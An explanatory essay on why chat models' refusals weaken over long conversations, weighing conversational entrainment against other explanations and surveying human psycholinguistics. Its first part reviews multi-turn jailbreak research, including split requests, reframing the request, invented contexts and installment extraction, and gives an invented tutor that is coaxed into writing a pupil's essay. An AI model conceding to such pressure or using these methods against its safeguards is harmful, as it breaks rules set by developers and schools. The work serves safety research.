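# Conversational entrainment and the weakening of refusals in long conversations with language models

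## Refusals that weaken over a conversation

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages. Companies also train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and businesses that put a model into a product often add their own rules. Refusals of both kinds can weaken as a conversation goes on. A model may refuse a request in its first reply and grant it thirty messages later, even though nobody has changed the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged this in August 2025, after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the company's blog post: "As the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade."

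People also change as they talk to one another, picking up each other's words and settling on shared names for things. Psycholinguists call this entrainment. If a shared name carries an assumption about whether the thing is acceptable, something like entrainment might partly explain why models' refusals weaken, but it might also be unrelated. Finding out requires knowing what a model keeps from one message to the next.

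### What a model has to go on

A language model keeps very little from one message to the next. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, stay the same throughout the conversation. For every reply, the model processes the whole transcript again, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies, with the newest message last. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history with each request. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise describes each request as independent and stateless. Both companies offer to store the conversation for the developer, but this only removes the need to resend it, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on every turn.

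Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, write this as

$$r_t = M(H_{t-1} \oplus p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $H_{t-1}$ is everything both parties wrote before it, $\oplus$ joins the two end to end, and $r_t$ is the reply of the model $M$. The message and the reply then become part of the history $H_t$. Note that $M$ has no subscript. The model at turn fifty is the model at turn one, and only $H$ has grown. So whatever a conversation does to a model's willingness to refuse, it does through the text in $H$.

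"Text" here includes more than the visible conversation. Some interfaces feed a model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns back in along with its visible replies. ChatGPT can also carry short notes about serious safety concerns from one chat into another, where the model receives them as input, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

A model may also refuse a request and later grant it by chance. It assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software usually draws from them, so the same transcript can yield a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. If a model grants a request one time in ten, a user who makes ten independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$, even though the model's disposition has not changed. A refusal followed by compliance is therefore weak evidence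 that refusals have weakened. Testing for that requires measuring the rate of refusal at each turn.

A model receives its own earlier replies as input, along with the rest of the conversation, and according to Anthropic's guide, a developer can write those replies instead of using Claude's. (Newer Claude models no longer accept a hand-written opening for the reply they are about to give, but they still accept invented earlier replies.) An experimenter can therefore change one word in an old reply, leave the rest of the transcript alone, and see whether the next reply differs, a controlled change that nobody can make to a human participant's memory.

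### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous collection of text. It can then continue almost any document in the voice of almost any character. Instruction tuning then teaches it to play one character, a helpful assistant that follows instructions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) list the usual methods: imitating curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the assistant should behave.

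Refusal training happens at the same stage and rewards the model for declining requests that it should decline. Most such training uses short, single-prompt examples and gives feedback on isolated replies, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026). If that is right, a refusal at turn fifty depends on how well training on single prompts generalises to long conversations. Some developers now train for longer exchanges too. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent from the surrounding conversation. In its internal tests of long single conversations, this training improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to others.

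A refusal can also rest on an instruction in the transcript. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a maths tutor that the developer has told to offer a ninth-grade pupil hints and withhold the full solution. If the pupil asks for the solution anyway, the developer's instruction should take precedence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* generalises this by giving every instruction a level of authority, with higher levels overriding lower ones. The tutor's rule is weaker than a rule against helping to build bombs, because the same model would solve the problem if the developer had said nothing. Results about tutors may therefore not carry over to refusals that training has instilled directly.

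### Three kinds of drift

Researchers use "drift" to mean several things. *Drift No More?* (2025) distinguishes context drift, the loss or corruption of information from earlier in a conversation, from alignment drift, a departure from intended behaviour or values, and cites other work on "task drift" and "instruction drift". Discussions of refusals need to distinguish three phenomena.

Safety drift is a decline, over the course of a conversation, in a model's tendency to refuse or correct what it would refuse or correct at the start. Salmani and Lewis measured it in three open-weight models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a separate classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the goal, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to 38 to 61% by the sixth reply and 15 to 44% by the fifty-first. Each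 figure is the share of safe replies at that point in the conversation, so the fall is not explained by the user having had more attempts.

Mounting pressure does not appear to explain the weakening either. The classifier rated the simulated user's messages as safer over time while the model's replies got worse, which suggests that something in the accumulated history contributed. However, Salmani and Lewis warn that a message can look safe to a classifier and still serve a harmful goal. The experiment was also not designed to separate the effects of repetition, conversation length, the user's wording and the model's own earlier concessions, and it covered only two harmful goals.

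Models' tendency to decline seems unusually easy to weaken, even when nothing harmful is at stake. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) compared presenting all the options for a medical question at once with spreading them over several turns. Spreading them out lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points on average, and the rate at which models rightly abstained from answering by 32.4. A firm first refusal also gives only limited reassurance about later replies. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores regardless of how safe the first reply was, although first-turn safety still helped predict the safety of the conversation as a whole.

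In a **divided request**, the user splits an objectionable request so that no single message looks objectionable. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes such attacks, and *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) uses pairs of three-message dialogues to test whether models recognize them. The dialogues in each pair share their first two user messages and differ only in whether the last has a harmful purpose. That last message can look ambiguous without the history. A model that fails this test may never have refused anything, in which case it has failed to connect the messages and no refusal has weakened.

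In *Leaks by Installments*, Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026) told two small models acting as tutors not to give away the answers to maths problems, then had a scripted learner ask for one intermediate step at a time, each in a new session. Without any further safeguard, the learner got the final answer in 43% of attempts against one tutor and in all attempts against the other. Each session began with an empty transcript, so neither the learner's earlier messages nor any shared vocabulary could have influenced the tutor. Entrainment therefore cannot explain any part of this result.

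**Drift without an attack.** A model's judgement or character can shift even when nobody is trying to shift it. Persona drift is movement of a model's behaviour or activations (the internal values it computes while processing text) away from its trained assistant character. Lu and colleagues tracked it in three models talking to simulated users. The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Similar drift occurs in products. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 sessions between an AI care assistant and older adults. In the sessions on physical wellness, the share of the assistant's turns that showed drift rose from 3% in the first tenth to a peak of 38% a little past the middle. Shifts can also be sudden. In *Model vs. User*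 (2026), one model expressed its values strongly in the first reply and far more mildly from the second onward, while another stayed fairly steady throughout.

An explanation of one of these patterns need not explain the others, and a remedy for one may make another worse. Closer attention to the earlier transcript should help a model recognise a request that has been split across messages. But if a model grants repeated requests because its own earlier concessions influence it, closer attention to those concessions could make the problem worse. In their work on persona drift, Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and hardly at all on its position one turn earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual slide.

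Some failures in long conversations are not drift. *ADVERSA* (2026) put models through 15 adversarial conversations and recorded four successful jailbreaks (cases where a user obtains content that the model is supposed to refuse). Three of the four came in the first round, when no earlier exchange could have weakened the refusal. Failures that come later may not be drift either. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a set of real ChatGPT conversations chosen because the first reply broke no requirement and a later one did. That pattern is equally consistent with a weakened refusal, a request split across several turns, or a user who simply asked for something worse later on.

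### The essay and the sample

A harmless invented case illustrates the question about entrainment. A school instructs a tutoring model to help pupils write but never to write their essays for them. A pupil asks for an assigned essay on the causes of the First World War, and the tutor declines and offers an outline. The pupil takes the outline, asks what a good introduction would look like, and starts calling what they want "the sample". Soon the tutor uses the word too, explaining what the sample should cover. A few messages later, the pupil asks for the rest of the sample, and the tutor writes an 800-word essay on the assigned question, ready to hand in.

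"The sample" is a framing, meaning a description of a thing or request that carries assumptions about what it is and whether it is acceptable. Tutors often show pupils samples but are not supposed to write their homework, and the eight hundred words here are both a sample and the homework.

Real tutoring models fail in comparable ways. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, gave tutors the solutions to maths problems, told them not to reveal the solutions, and tried six kinds of pressure. One kind, "request shaping", recasts the request so that giving the answer seems reasonable, much as the pupil does with "the sample". The most effective kind, a made-up context in which disclosure looked necessary, got the answer in 74% of conversations on average, against 47% for emotional pressure. Most of these tutors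 were small models, and GPT-5 was far more resistant, though its hints sometimes gave too much away. Zhao and colleagues counted leaks and the turns before them, but did not track whether the tutors had taken up the pupils' words, so the study does not show whether entrainment contributed to the leaks.

The transcript doesn't show whether the tutor's use of the word "sample" helped cause the tutor to write the essay, because it would look the same under three explanations. Using the word may have led the tutor to treat the request as outside the rule. The pupil's use of the word may have been enough to do that, with the tutor's repetition a by-product. Or the pupil's persistence may have made the tutor give in, and a tutor about to give in may use whatever name the pupil uses.

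Convergence is a measurable increase in how closely one party's language resembles the other's, whatever the cause. Two possible explanations are entrainment and priming. Entrainment is convergence on shared terms and framings through interaction with a particular partner. When two speakers temporarily agree to describe something in a certain way, they have made a conceptual pact. Priming is the increased likelihood of using a word or sentence structure after encountering it recently, whoever produced it. If only priming influenced the tutor, the word "sample" in a pasted textbook page should have affected its vocabulary about as much as the pupil's use of the word did. If entrainment was involved, it should matter that this pupil and this tutor had been using the word with each other.

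In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour in response to patterns in its input, with no change to its weights. It often works through demonstrations, which are example exchanges from which the model may infer how to respond. A model's own earlier replies can also serve as demonstrations. On this account, the word may be irrelevant. The tutor gave an outline and then an introduction, so the transcript came to show a tutor that supplies a little more each time.

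Li and colleagues observed that explicit refusals in the history can reinforce later refusals, so the tutor's opening "no" should have helped it keep refusing. Salmani and Lewis suspect that partial refusals can instead encourage a model to continue its earlier concessions. The tutor's first reply combined a refusal with a small concession, and it is hard to tell from the transcript alone whether it served as an example of refusing or of conceding.

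## Experiments on how people converge in dialogue

The pupil and the tutor ended up with a shared name for what the pupil wanted. People do this all the time, and psychologists have studied it in the laboratory for decades. Their experiments show fairly clearly when people keep using a shared name, but much less clearly why they do.

### The maze game

Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, had pairs of Glasgow undergraduates play a cooperative computer game from separate rooms. Each player saw a maze of small boxes joined by paths, some of them blocked by gates. Players could see their own marker and goal but not their partner's. A player's gates changed only when the partner stepped onto certain boxes, which were marked only on the player's screen. So a player who was stuck had to find out where the partner was and tell them how to reach the right box.

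The 29 pairs played 56 games and gave 1,396 descriptions of places in a maze. Garrod and Anderson sorted these into four schemes. In 37% of descriptions, the player gave a route from a landmark, such as "go two along and two up" from the bottom right corner. In 23%, the player gave coordinates, such as "C 4", and in another 23%, a line of boxes and a position on it. In the remaining 17%, the player picked out a shape, such as a rectangle, and gave a position within it.

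To measure agreement, Garrod and Anderson ranked the schemes by how often each player used them, then added up the differences between two players' rankings. Identical rankings score 0 and unrelated ones average about 5. Players from different pairs differed by an average of 4.1 in the first game and 4.6 in the second, while partners differed by 1.87 and 1.6. Partners also agreed more in the second game than in the first. Of 20 pairs who played two comparable games, 10 shared a favourite scheme in the first game and 19 in the second. About six pairs would be expected to share one by chance.

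Simple repetition doesn't explain this very well. Of the 36 players with a clear favourite in both games, half had a different favourite in the second. The number who favoured shapes fell from nine to two, while the number who favoured coordinates rose from four to eleven. If players had only repeated what they last heard, the schemes that were common at the start should mostly have stayed common. Instead, partners moved together toward more abstract schemes.

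Sharing words also meant sharing a picture of the maze. One pair might use "row" only for vertical lines of boxes and another only for horizontal ones. Seven pairs said things like "the second row from the bottom", and were happy to call the lowest one "the bottom row". Six other pairs said just "the second row", and typically preferred "the first row" or "the bottom line" for the one at the edge. Garrod and Anderson concluded that "row" had a slightly different meaning in the two groups. A player who picked up a partner's phrase was therefore also picking up a way of dividing up the maze. (Whether picking up a phrase can change what someone is willing to accept is another matter, and nothing in a maze game bears on it.)

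The same pattern appears in how people name things outside maze experiments. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, writes that people's word choices vary a lot between conversations but very little within one.

### Three explanations

One explanation is priming, on which the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod based their 2004 account of dialogue. As Dunn and Cai (2025) describe it in *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, hearing a word activates the hearer's representation of it, and some of that activation lingers, so the hearer is more likely to use the same word when they speak. The same goes for accents, sentence structures and ways of picturing a situation. Convergence at one level also makes convergence at the others easier, so two people who start by sharing words tend to end up sharing an understanding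 of what they are discussing. Speakers can also work out what their partner knows, but Pickering and Garrod treated this as an optional step that takes more effort and is useful mainly when the automatic process fails.

The best experimental evidence for priming between speakers comes from Holly Branigan and colleagues. *Divergence in Dialogue* (Healey, Purver and Howes, 2014) describes their task, in which a participant took turns describing pictures with a partner who was secretly following a script. Each picture came with a verb such as "give", which English allows in two structures, "the girl giving the book to the boy" or "the girl giving the boy the book". When the partner used one structure, the participant became more likely to use it for the next picture, even if that picture had a different verb. The effect may not depend much on being addressed. *How desirable is alignment between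 LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reports that speakers tended to repeat a previous speaker's structure even when they had only been side participants in the exchange.

Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan offered a different explanation in 1996. They proposed that speakers form conceptual pacts with their partners and use the shared word to mark the agreement. On this view, speakers remember the partner along with the word.

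The third explanation is social. Howard Giles's communication accommodation theory, which dates from the 1970s, holds that people adjust how they speak to manage their relations with others. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) lists affiliation, identity and efficient communication among their goals. According to the theory, people converge more with those they want to be close to and may deliberately diverge from members of a group they don't belong to.

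These explanations predict different things when the partner changes. Suppose a speaker has been saying "the sample" with one partner and then switches to another. If priming is responsible, the speaker should keep saying "sample" while the word is fresh, whoever is listening. If a pact is responsible, the speaker should be more willing to go back to "essay", because the new partner isn't part of the pact. If accommodation is responsible, the choice depends on who the new partner is. The speaker should adopt the new partner's word if they want to get on with them, and might avoid it if they want to keep a distance.

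Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, have a compact way of writing down how much the partner matters. In their model a speaker's preference for an utterance $u$ is a blend:

$$P_\omega(u;\Pi) = \omega\,P(u;\Pi) + (1-\omega)\,P(u)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the partner's identity as the speaker sees it, $P(u;\Pi)$ is the preference tailored to that partner, $P(u)$ is the speaker's generic preference, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the speaker gives to the partner. At $\omega = 0$, swapping the partner changes nothing as long as the speaker has heard the same words, which pure priming also predicts. A partner effect means $\omega$ is above zero, but the cause could be a pact, a social motive or something else.

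### What happens when the partner changes

Brennan and Clark's card-matching experiments found partner effects. Speakers who had settled on an overly specific name for an object kept using it with the same partner even when a plainer name would have been enough. They were more likely to drop it with a new partner. Priming can explain why the name persisted, but it does not easily explain why changing the listener made a difference.

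Who is speaking also affects how listeners understand a name. Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan tested this in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), which distinguishes between a precedent for calling an object by a certain name and a pact with the person who used that name. Wu and Cai report that listeners found a new name for a familiar object harder to understand when it came from the partner who had established the old name than when it came from someone with whom they had no pact. This supports the pact explanation, because a precedent alone should have made the new name equally awkward from either speaker.

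Zhenguang Cai and colleagues (2025) had a partner relay the definition of a word and asked speakers who knew two dialects to supply the word. Speakers said "apartment" more often, and "flat" less often, to a partner who sounded American. The effect was no weaker when speakers read the definition and heard no accent. When two partners with different dialects alternated, speakers switched to the variant that suited the current listener. Because the partner didn't have to say the word first, the results show that beliefs about a listener can influence word choice without priming from that listener's wording. This is different from convergence on a word just heard.

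However, a partner effect doesn't prove that anyone made an agreement. William Horton and Richard Gerrig argue that ordinary memory would produce the same pattern, because a familiar partner acts as a retrieval cue for the words used with them and a new partner doesn't. One direct test, by Ahn and Brown-Schmidt (2020), found no larger partner effect when speakers had to recall the object from memory. This counts somewhat against the idea, though their task made it easy to remember which partner knew what. Wu and Cai treat the memory account as a possible mechanism behind partner effects and consider it compatible with their own model.

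The experiment closest to the pupil and "the sample" is probably one by Y. Zhang and Cai (2026), because it studied a way of describing people and not just a single word. The partner kept calling a doctor "the white coat", which identifies the person by appearance instead of occupation. Speakers then used appearance to identify people in pictures the partner had never described, such as calling a lawyer someone "wearing a tie". They did this more when they could communicate with the partner than when a staged technical fault meant the partner couldn't hear them. Wu and Cai report the interpretation that speakers adjusted both implicitly and strategically, and that a communicative goal strengthened the strategic adjustment. So priming and partner-directed choice may well operate together, and finding one in an experiment doesn't rule out the other.

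Speakers who adjust their language strategically often do so to be understood. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues (2021) had Mandarin speakers play an online naming game with a partner who was really a set of recordings. The partner named pictures that had two acceptable names, like "bus" and "coach" in English. Participants reused the partner's word more when they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker than when they believed the partner was a native adult. When speakers doubt a partner's vocabulary, a word the partner has already used is a safe choice. Dunn and Cai argue that this kind of reasoning about the partner belongs at the core of accommodation theory, but the motive here is to be understood rather than to be liked.

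These experiments give weaker support to more purely social motives, at least for convergence in sentence structure. *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor* (2019) paired speakers with a partner who repeated their passive sentences either 90% or 10% of the time. If people converge to return a favour, speakers with the 90% partner should have converged more, but the study found no evidence that they did. This null result is weak because the comparison relied on participants producing passives spontaneously. In typed dialogue, language learners converged more with native speakers than with other learners, which runs against the pattern for less competent partners. They may have done so because of the native speakers' status, or simply because it is a sensible way to learn a language.

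Who their partner is clearly affects the names and descriptions people choose, and pacts or something like them explain this better than priming alone. The evidence favors priming as the explanation for convergence in sentence structure, but most of it comes from tightly controlled tasks. In Branigan's experiments, participants could only describe a picture or say "Please repeat".

### Ordinary conversation

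Healey and colleagues tested whether structural priming occurs in ordinary conversation. They used two collections of recorded British conversation, one with 6,616 turns by 92 people and the other with 95,169 turns by 2,020 people. For each turn, they measured how much grammatical structure it shared with each of the partner's previous five turns, from 0 for no match to 1 for a verbatim repeat. As a baseline, they built artificial conversations in which each person's real turns alternated with turns drawn at random from the rest of the collection. They also adjusted for shared words, because two turns that share a verb are likely to share some structure.

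Structural similarity to the partner's last turn was below the chance level, by 0.024 in the smaller collection and 0.011 in the larger, and it rose to about the chance level for earlier turns. This contradicts the idea that priming drives conversation, which predicts that real partners repeat each other's structures more than the artificial ones do, and most of all in the very next turn. People also did not repeat their own structures more than chance. Word repetition was by far the strongest predictor of structural repetition.

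Healey and colleagues' explanation is that people reuse each other's words to do something new with them, such as disagree, correct, elaborate, or turn a statement into a question. Someone who only echoed their partner's sentence structures would be poor at conversation. In one exchange, a speaker mentions that it's Eileen's anniversary and the other replies "Oh bugger Eileen!", repeating the name in a sentence with a different structure.

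The simplest defense of priming is that Branigan's result still stands. Healey and colleagues accept that priming occurs in such experiments, but conclude that in ordinary conversation the need to respond productively overwhelms it.

Their adjustment for shared words is more open to dispute. If priming works partly through words, holding words constant removes some of the effect being studied. A subtler problem is that the words two random turns share are probably mostly grammatical ones, such as "the" and "it", which bring structure with them. Real partners also share names and topic words, which can go into almost any sentence. Two turns with the same amount of word overlap could therefore differ in structure without anybody avoiding the partner's syntax.

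The kind of conversation seems to matter too. An analysis by Reitter and colleagues, cited by Healey and colleagues, found that people repeated each other's structures more than chance when describing a route face to face, but less than chance when discussing set topics over the telephone. Another study of the same telephone conversations examined only five constructions and found above-chance repetition for three. A different pair of constructions seemed to show convergence in a corpus that mixed writing, monologue and formal interviews, but the effect disappeared when researchers kept only the unstructured dialogues.

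Chen and colleagues have since found more divergence, without adjusting for shared vocabulary. In 500 telephone calls between American strangers, they compared each turn with the partner's previous turn and with a random turn from another call. They measured sentence structure and ten classes of function words (pronouns, articles, prepositions and the like), which depend less on topic than nouns do. Turns were less similar to the partner's previous turn than to the random turn, by 0.031 for function words and 0.014 for sentence structure. Part of this difference may arise because one person tells a story while the other says "yeah" and "right", which makes neighbouring turns differ whatever the speakers' styles. Chen and colleagues cite a broader account in which people converge in their understanding while taking on complementary roles. They also cite a study of joint problem-solving in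 which words and structures became less similar as meanings became more similar.

The answer also depends on the measure. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used one that compares a reply's use of some feature after a message that has the feature with its overall rate of use:

$$\text{Conv}(B \to A, t) = P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1)$$

Here $a^t = 1$ means that A's message contains the feature $t$, and $b^t = 1$ means that B's reply does. By this measure, people converge. In two collections of English text dialogue, one of everyday conversations and one of technical support chats, function words scored between 0.02 and 0.04 and common nouns between 0.10 and 0.13. A noun score of 0.10 means that a reply was ten percentage points more likely to contain a given noun if the message before it did. Much of that must come from the two people talking about the same thing.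 Most of the nouns Blevins chose had synonyms, which makes the scores slightly better evidence of convergence, but they don't show that anyone chose the partner's word over a synonym.

This evidence does not bear directly on the maze game, because Garrod and Anderson measured how people described locations and compared partners with other people doing the same task. It does undermine the idea that people in conversation become more alike in every way. If the tutor's "sample" resembles anything in the human evidence, it is the shared name for something both parties need to talk about. Convergence is best established for such names, and the partner matters most there.

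### When the partner is a machine

Brennan noted in 1996 that people also often adopt the terms used by text and speech systems, in a way that only partly resembles entrainment between people. Later experiments isolated the effect of people's beliefs about their partner by keeping the partner's behaviour the same and changing only the description of the partner.

Branigan and colleagues (2011) used the naming game with pictures that each had two acceptable names. Participants reused their partner's name for a picture more often when they thought the partner was a computer than when they thought it was a person, in both typed and spoken dialogue. They also reused it more often when they thought the computer was basic. Pearson and colleagues (2006) had found the same using a start-up screen that presented the computer as basic or advanced, although it behaved identically in both cases. *What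 Do We See in Them?* (2021) attributes such adaptation to people's mental models of the machine, which they use to guess what it will understand.

That fits the results for children and non-native speakers. Wu and Cai's model includes a parameter called fidelity, the speaker's belief about how reliably the partner connects words with meanings. The lower it is, the more effort the speaker should put into being understood, for example by reusing the partner's words. The effect is harder to explain by priming alone, since identical words from an identical script should prime people equally whichever start-up screen they saw.

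Not every kind of convergence depends on such beliefs. Dunn and Cai ran three experiments in which a supposed human or computer partner either always or never added unnecessary detail, as in "the blue square" when the screen showed only one square. In all three, participants added more unnecessary detail if their partner did, and Wu and Cai report no detectable difference between the two kinds of partner in how strongly participants matched them. Dunn and Cai's explanation is that people match a level of detail largely automatically but choose names partly with a goal in mind. Participants' impressions of the partner's competence did make some difference, though, so the matching is not entirely automatic.

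If people converged more with those older machines because they thought the machines were poor at language, the extra convergence should shrink with systems that are obviously fluent. Blevins measured convergence in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, taking up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. In English, users converged with ChatGPT about as much as people do with one another. Their function words scored 0.035 toward ChatGPT, against 0.020 to 0.036 between people, and their nouns scored 0.141, against 0.103 to 0.132. (ChatGPT converged with its users far more.) The one clear exception was negation, where users scored 0.081 toward ChatGPT and people showed no significant convergence toward each other. Blevins had human comparison data only for English, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old.

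Results from spoken dialogue conflict. In *Artificial Influence* (2025), as Wu and Cai describe it, Li had the same human confederate talk to participants, some of whom believed they were hearing an AI. Those participants repeated the confederate's sentence structures less than the others did, although earlier experiments with computers had led psychologists to expect the opposite. But *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) found stronger structural priming when second-language speakers talked to an AI voice partner than when they talked to a person, even after controlling for how much the partner said. The two results may be compatible, because Li changed only what people believed about the speaker, while the AI in the second study also spoke differently from the person. Its long, grammatically regular turns would give learners plenty of clear examples to copy. Learners may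 also have more reason to copy than native speakers do.

There is some evidence that people converge toward a model more as a conversation goes on. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges, and compared each user message with the model's previous reply and with a random reply from another conversation. Users' function words were closer to those in the replies from their own conversation, and this difference grew slightly over ten turns, by about 0.004 per turn. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of individual conversations. Blevins found no consistent trend over turns, but measured how strongly each message responded to the one before it, and a steady response could still make the two sides more similar over time.

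Convergence grew only in pronouns. Users said "I" less, and their use of "you" moved toward the model's. But people also said "I" less as phone calls between humans went on. GPT-4o rarely uses "I", so a user who says it less for ordinary reasons will move toward the model's style without being influenced by it. This could explain at least part of the apparent convergence.

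## Whether shared wording changes what people accept

The experiments on dialogue measured whether people came to share names and descriptions, not whether sharing them made anyone more agreeable. Entrainment can explain why a refusal weakens only if a speaker who adopts a partner's terms also becomes more willing to accept the partner's view or grant the partner's request. Most of the research on people that seems to support this link concerns something slightly different.

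### What goes unchallenged

"All Fred's children are asleep" assumes that Fred has children. Philosophers call such an assumption a presupposition. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, pointed out that a missing presupposition rarely stops a conversation. Under Lewis's "rule of accommodation", roughly, if someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in force, that presupposition comes into force at that moment, other things being equal and within certain limits, unless somebody objects.

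When the pupil asks for "the rest of the sample", the request presupposes that a sample exists and that the tutor has already supplied part of it. If the tutor does not challenge this, both then treat it as settled.

Lewis applied the same rule to standards of precision. "Italy is boot-shaped" is acceptable only under loose standards. If a speaker gets away with it, the standards fall, and "France is hexagonal" becomes true enough as well. So letting one loose description pass can make room for others, and "sample" is a loose description of an essay that answers the assigned question. (Lewis thought that standards rise more smoothly than they fall, which should favour a pedantic tutor.)

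Permission works differently. Lewis imagines two people who both want one of them to control what the other may do. When the person in control calls something permissible, it becomes permissible, but the other person can't change what is permitted in this way. In the tutoring case the school has the authority, so the pupil can't make essay-writing permissible by talking as though it were. But the pupil can get a description accepted under which the text doesn't count as an essay, so that the school's rule doesn't seem to apply even though it hasn't changed.

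Accepting a proposition here means treating it as true for some reason, which need not be belief (Stalnaker 2002, *Common Ground*). A proposition is common ground if everyone in the conversation accepts it for the conversation's purposes, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on.

In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob at a party that "the man drinking a martini" is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier. He could correct her, but the drink doesn't matter, so he goes along with the description and learns something true about the man. Stalnaker's example ends there, but suppose Alice then asks Bob to drive the man home because of the martini. Now the drink matters, and Bob can say that it was only water. Having gone along with the phrase gives him no reason to drive the man home.

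A hearer can also believe a presupposition and still turn down what the speaker wants. Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob replies that the sister can take a bus. He now believes Alice has a sister, but he has rejected her excuse.

Lewis also describes two people working out a plan to steal plutonium. If one of them mentions "the getaway car" and the other doesn't object, the plan now includes a getaway car. But they may be making the plan only to show that the plant needs better security, so they can share the vocabulary and details of the theft without intending to steal anything.

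So a speaker can adopt a term and reject what it implies. The tutor could say, "A sample on your assigned question would be your essay, so I can't write the rest of this one." That reply uses the pupil's word and refuses the request. People often reuse each other's words to disagree, as Healey and colleagues suggested. The premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it could still be true as a tendency, which experiments would have to test.

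### Saying is believing

Higgins and Rholes published the first relevant experiment in 1978. *Shared Reality* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine, 2009) describes the design, which later studies have mostly kept. Participants read a short essay about a student whose behaviour could look good or bad. In one passage, for instance, the student has few contacts outside business and feels no need to rely on anyone, which could seem independent or aloof. The experimenter mentions in passing that a second person, the audience, likes or dislikes this student. Participants then describe the student without naming him, so that the audience can identify him.

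Most participants slant the description to suit the audience. Between ten minutes and several weeks later, they try to recall the original essay as accurately as they can, and their recollections are slanted the same way as their descriptions.

Producing the message seems to matter, because Higgins and Rholes found no such bias when participants knew the audience's attitude and expected to write a description but never wrote one. This gives the premise some support, since it suggests that a speaker's own adapted words can have an effect that merely knowing the partner's opinion does not.

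However, the adapted words alone are not enough. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, ran the experiment with 65 students in Cologne and added a step. After the participants wrote their descriptions, the experimenter told some of them that the audience had identified the student they had described and told others that the audience had not. A second experiment, with 66 students, left out the feedback and made the audience either a fellow university student or a trainee hairdresser. Two coders who didn't know the conditions rated how favourable each recollection was, from −5 to +5.

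| Condition | Average recall, audience liked the student | Average recall, audience disliked him | Effect of the audience's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience identified the student | 0.84 | −0.63 | $d = 1.23$ |
| Audience failed to identify him | 0.16 | 0.00 | No reliable effect |
| Audience was a fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | $d = 1.21$ |
| Audience was a trainee hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | No reliable effect |

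Here $d$ is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and 1.2 is a large effect for social psychology. The experiments are useful because participants slanted their messages in every condition. In the first experiment, they finished writing before hearing whether the audience had succeeded, so the writing itself cannot explain why only one group's memories shifted.

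The two null results deserve some caution because Echterhoff and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect effects of about 1.2 and could easily have missed a much smaller one. The recollections of people who wrote to the hairdresser also differ a little in the expected direction. But other studies show a similar pattern. Pinelli (2022) had people describe the same person to more than one audience, and their memories moved only toward the audience who then identified him. In *The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality*, students slanted their description of an employee for both a student temp and a company board member, but only those writing to the temp showed the memory bias.

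Whether slanting a message biases a person's own memory also depends on their motive. In experiments from 2008 that Echterhoff and colleagues review, some participants slanted their messages for money or to entertain the audience with a caricature. They slanted them more than participants in the standard condition did, but their memories showed no bias. *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* lists politeness as another motive that does not bias memory.

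The researchers propose that people who are unsure about someone treat a partner's opinion as evidence if they trust the partner and feel that the two of them see the matter the same way. In the hairdresser experiment, participants who put more trust in the audience's judgement of people also showed more bias. The test of whether trust explained the difference between the two audiences fell slightly short of statistical significance ($p = 0.09$), so the evidence for trust comes more from the studies as a whole than from this experiment.

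This is the closest human evidence for the premise, but it supports a narrower version. People who adapt their language to a partner can come to see an ambiguous subject differently if they trust that partner. The people who adapted their messages most showed no shift in memory, so the amount of convergence is a poor guide to how much someone's mind has changed. It is hard to say which group a chat model resembles. A model rewarded in training for replies that people rate highly seems more like the paid speakers than the trusting ones, but the comparison is loose.

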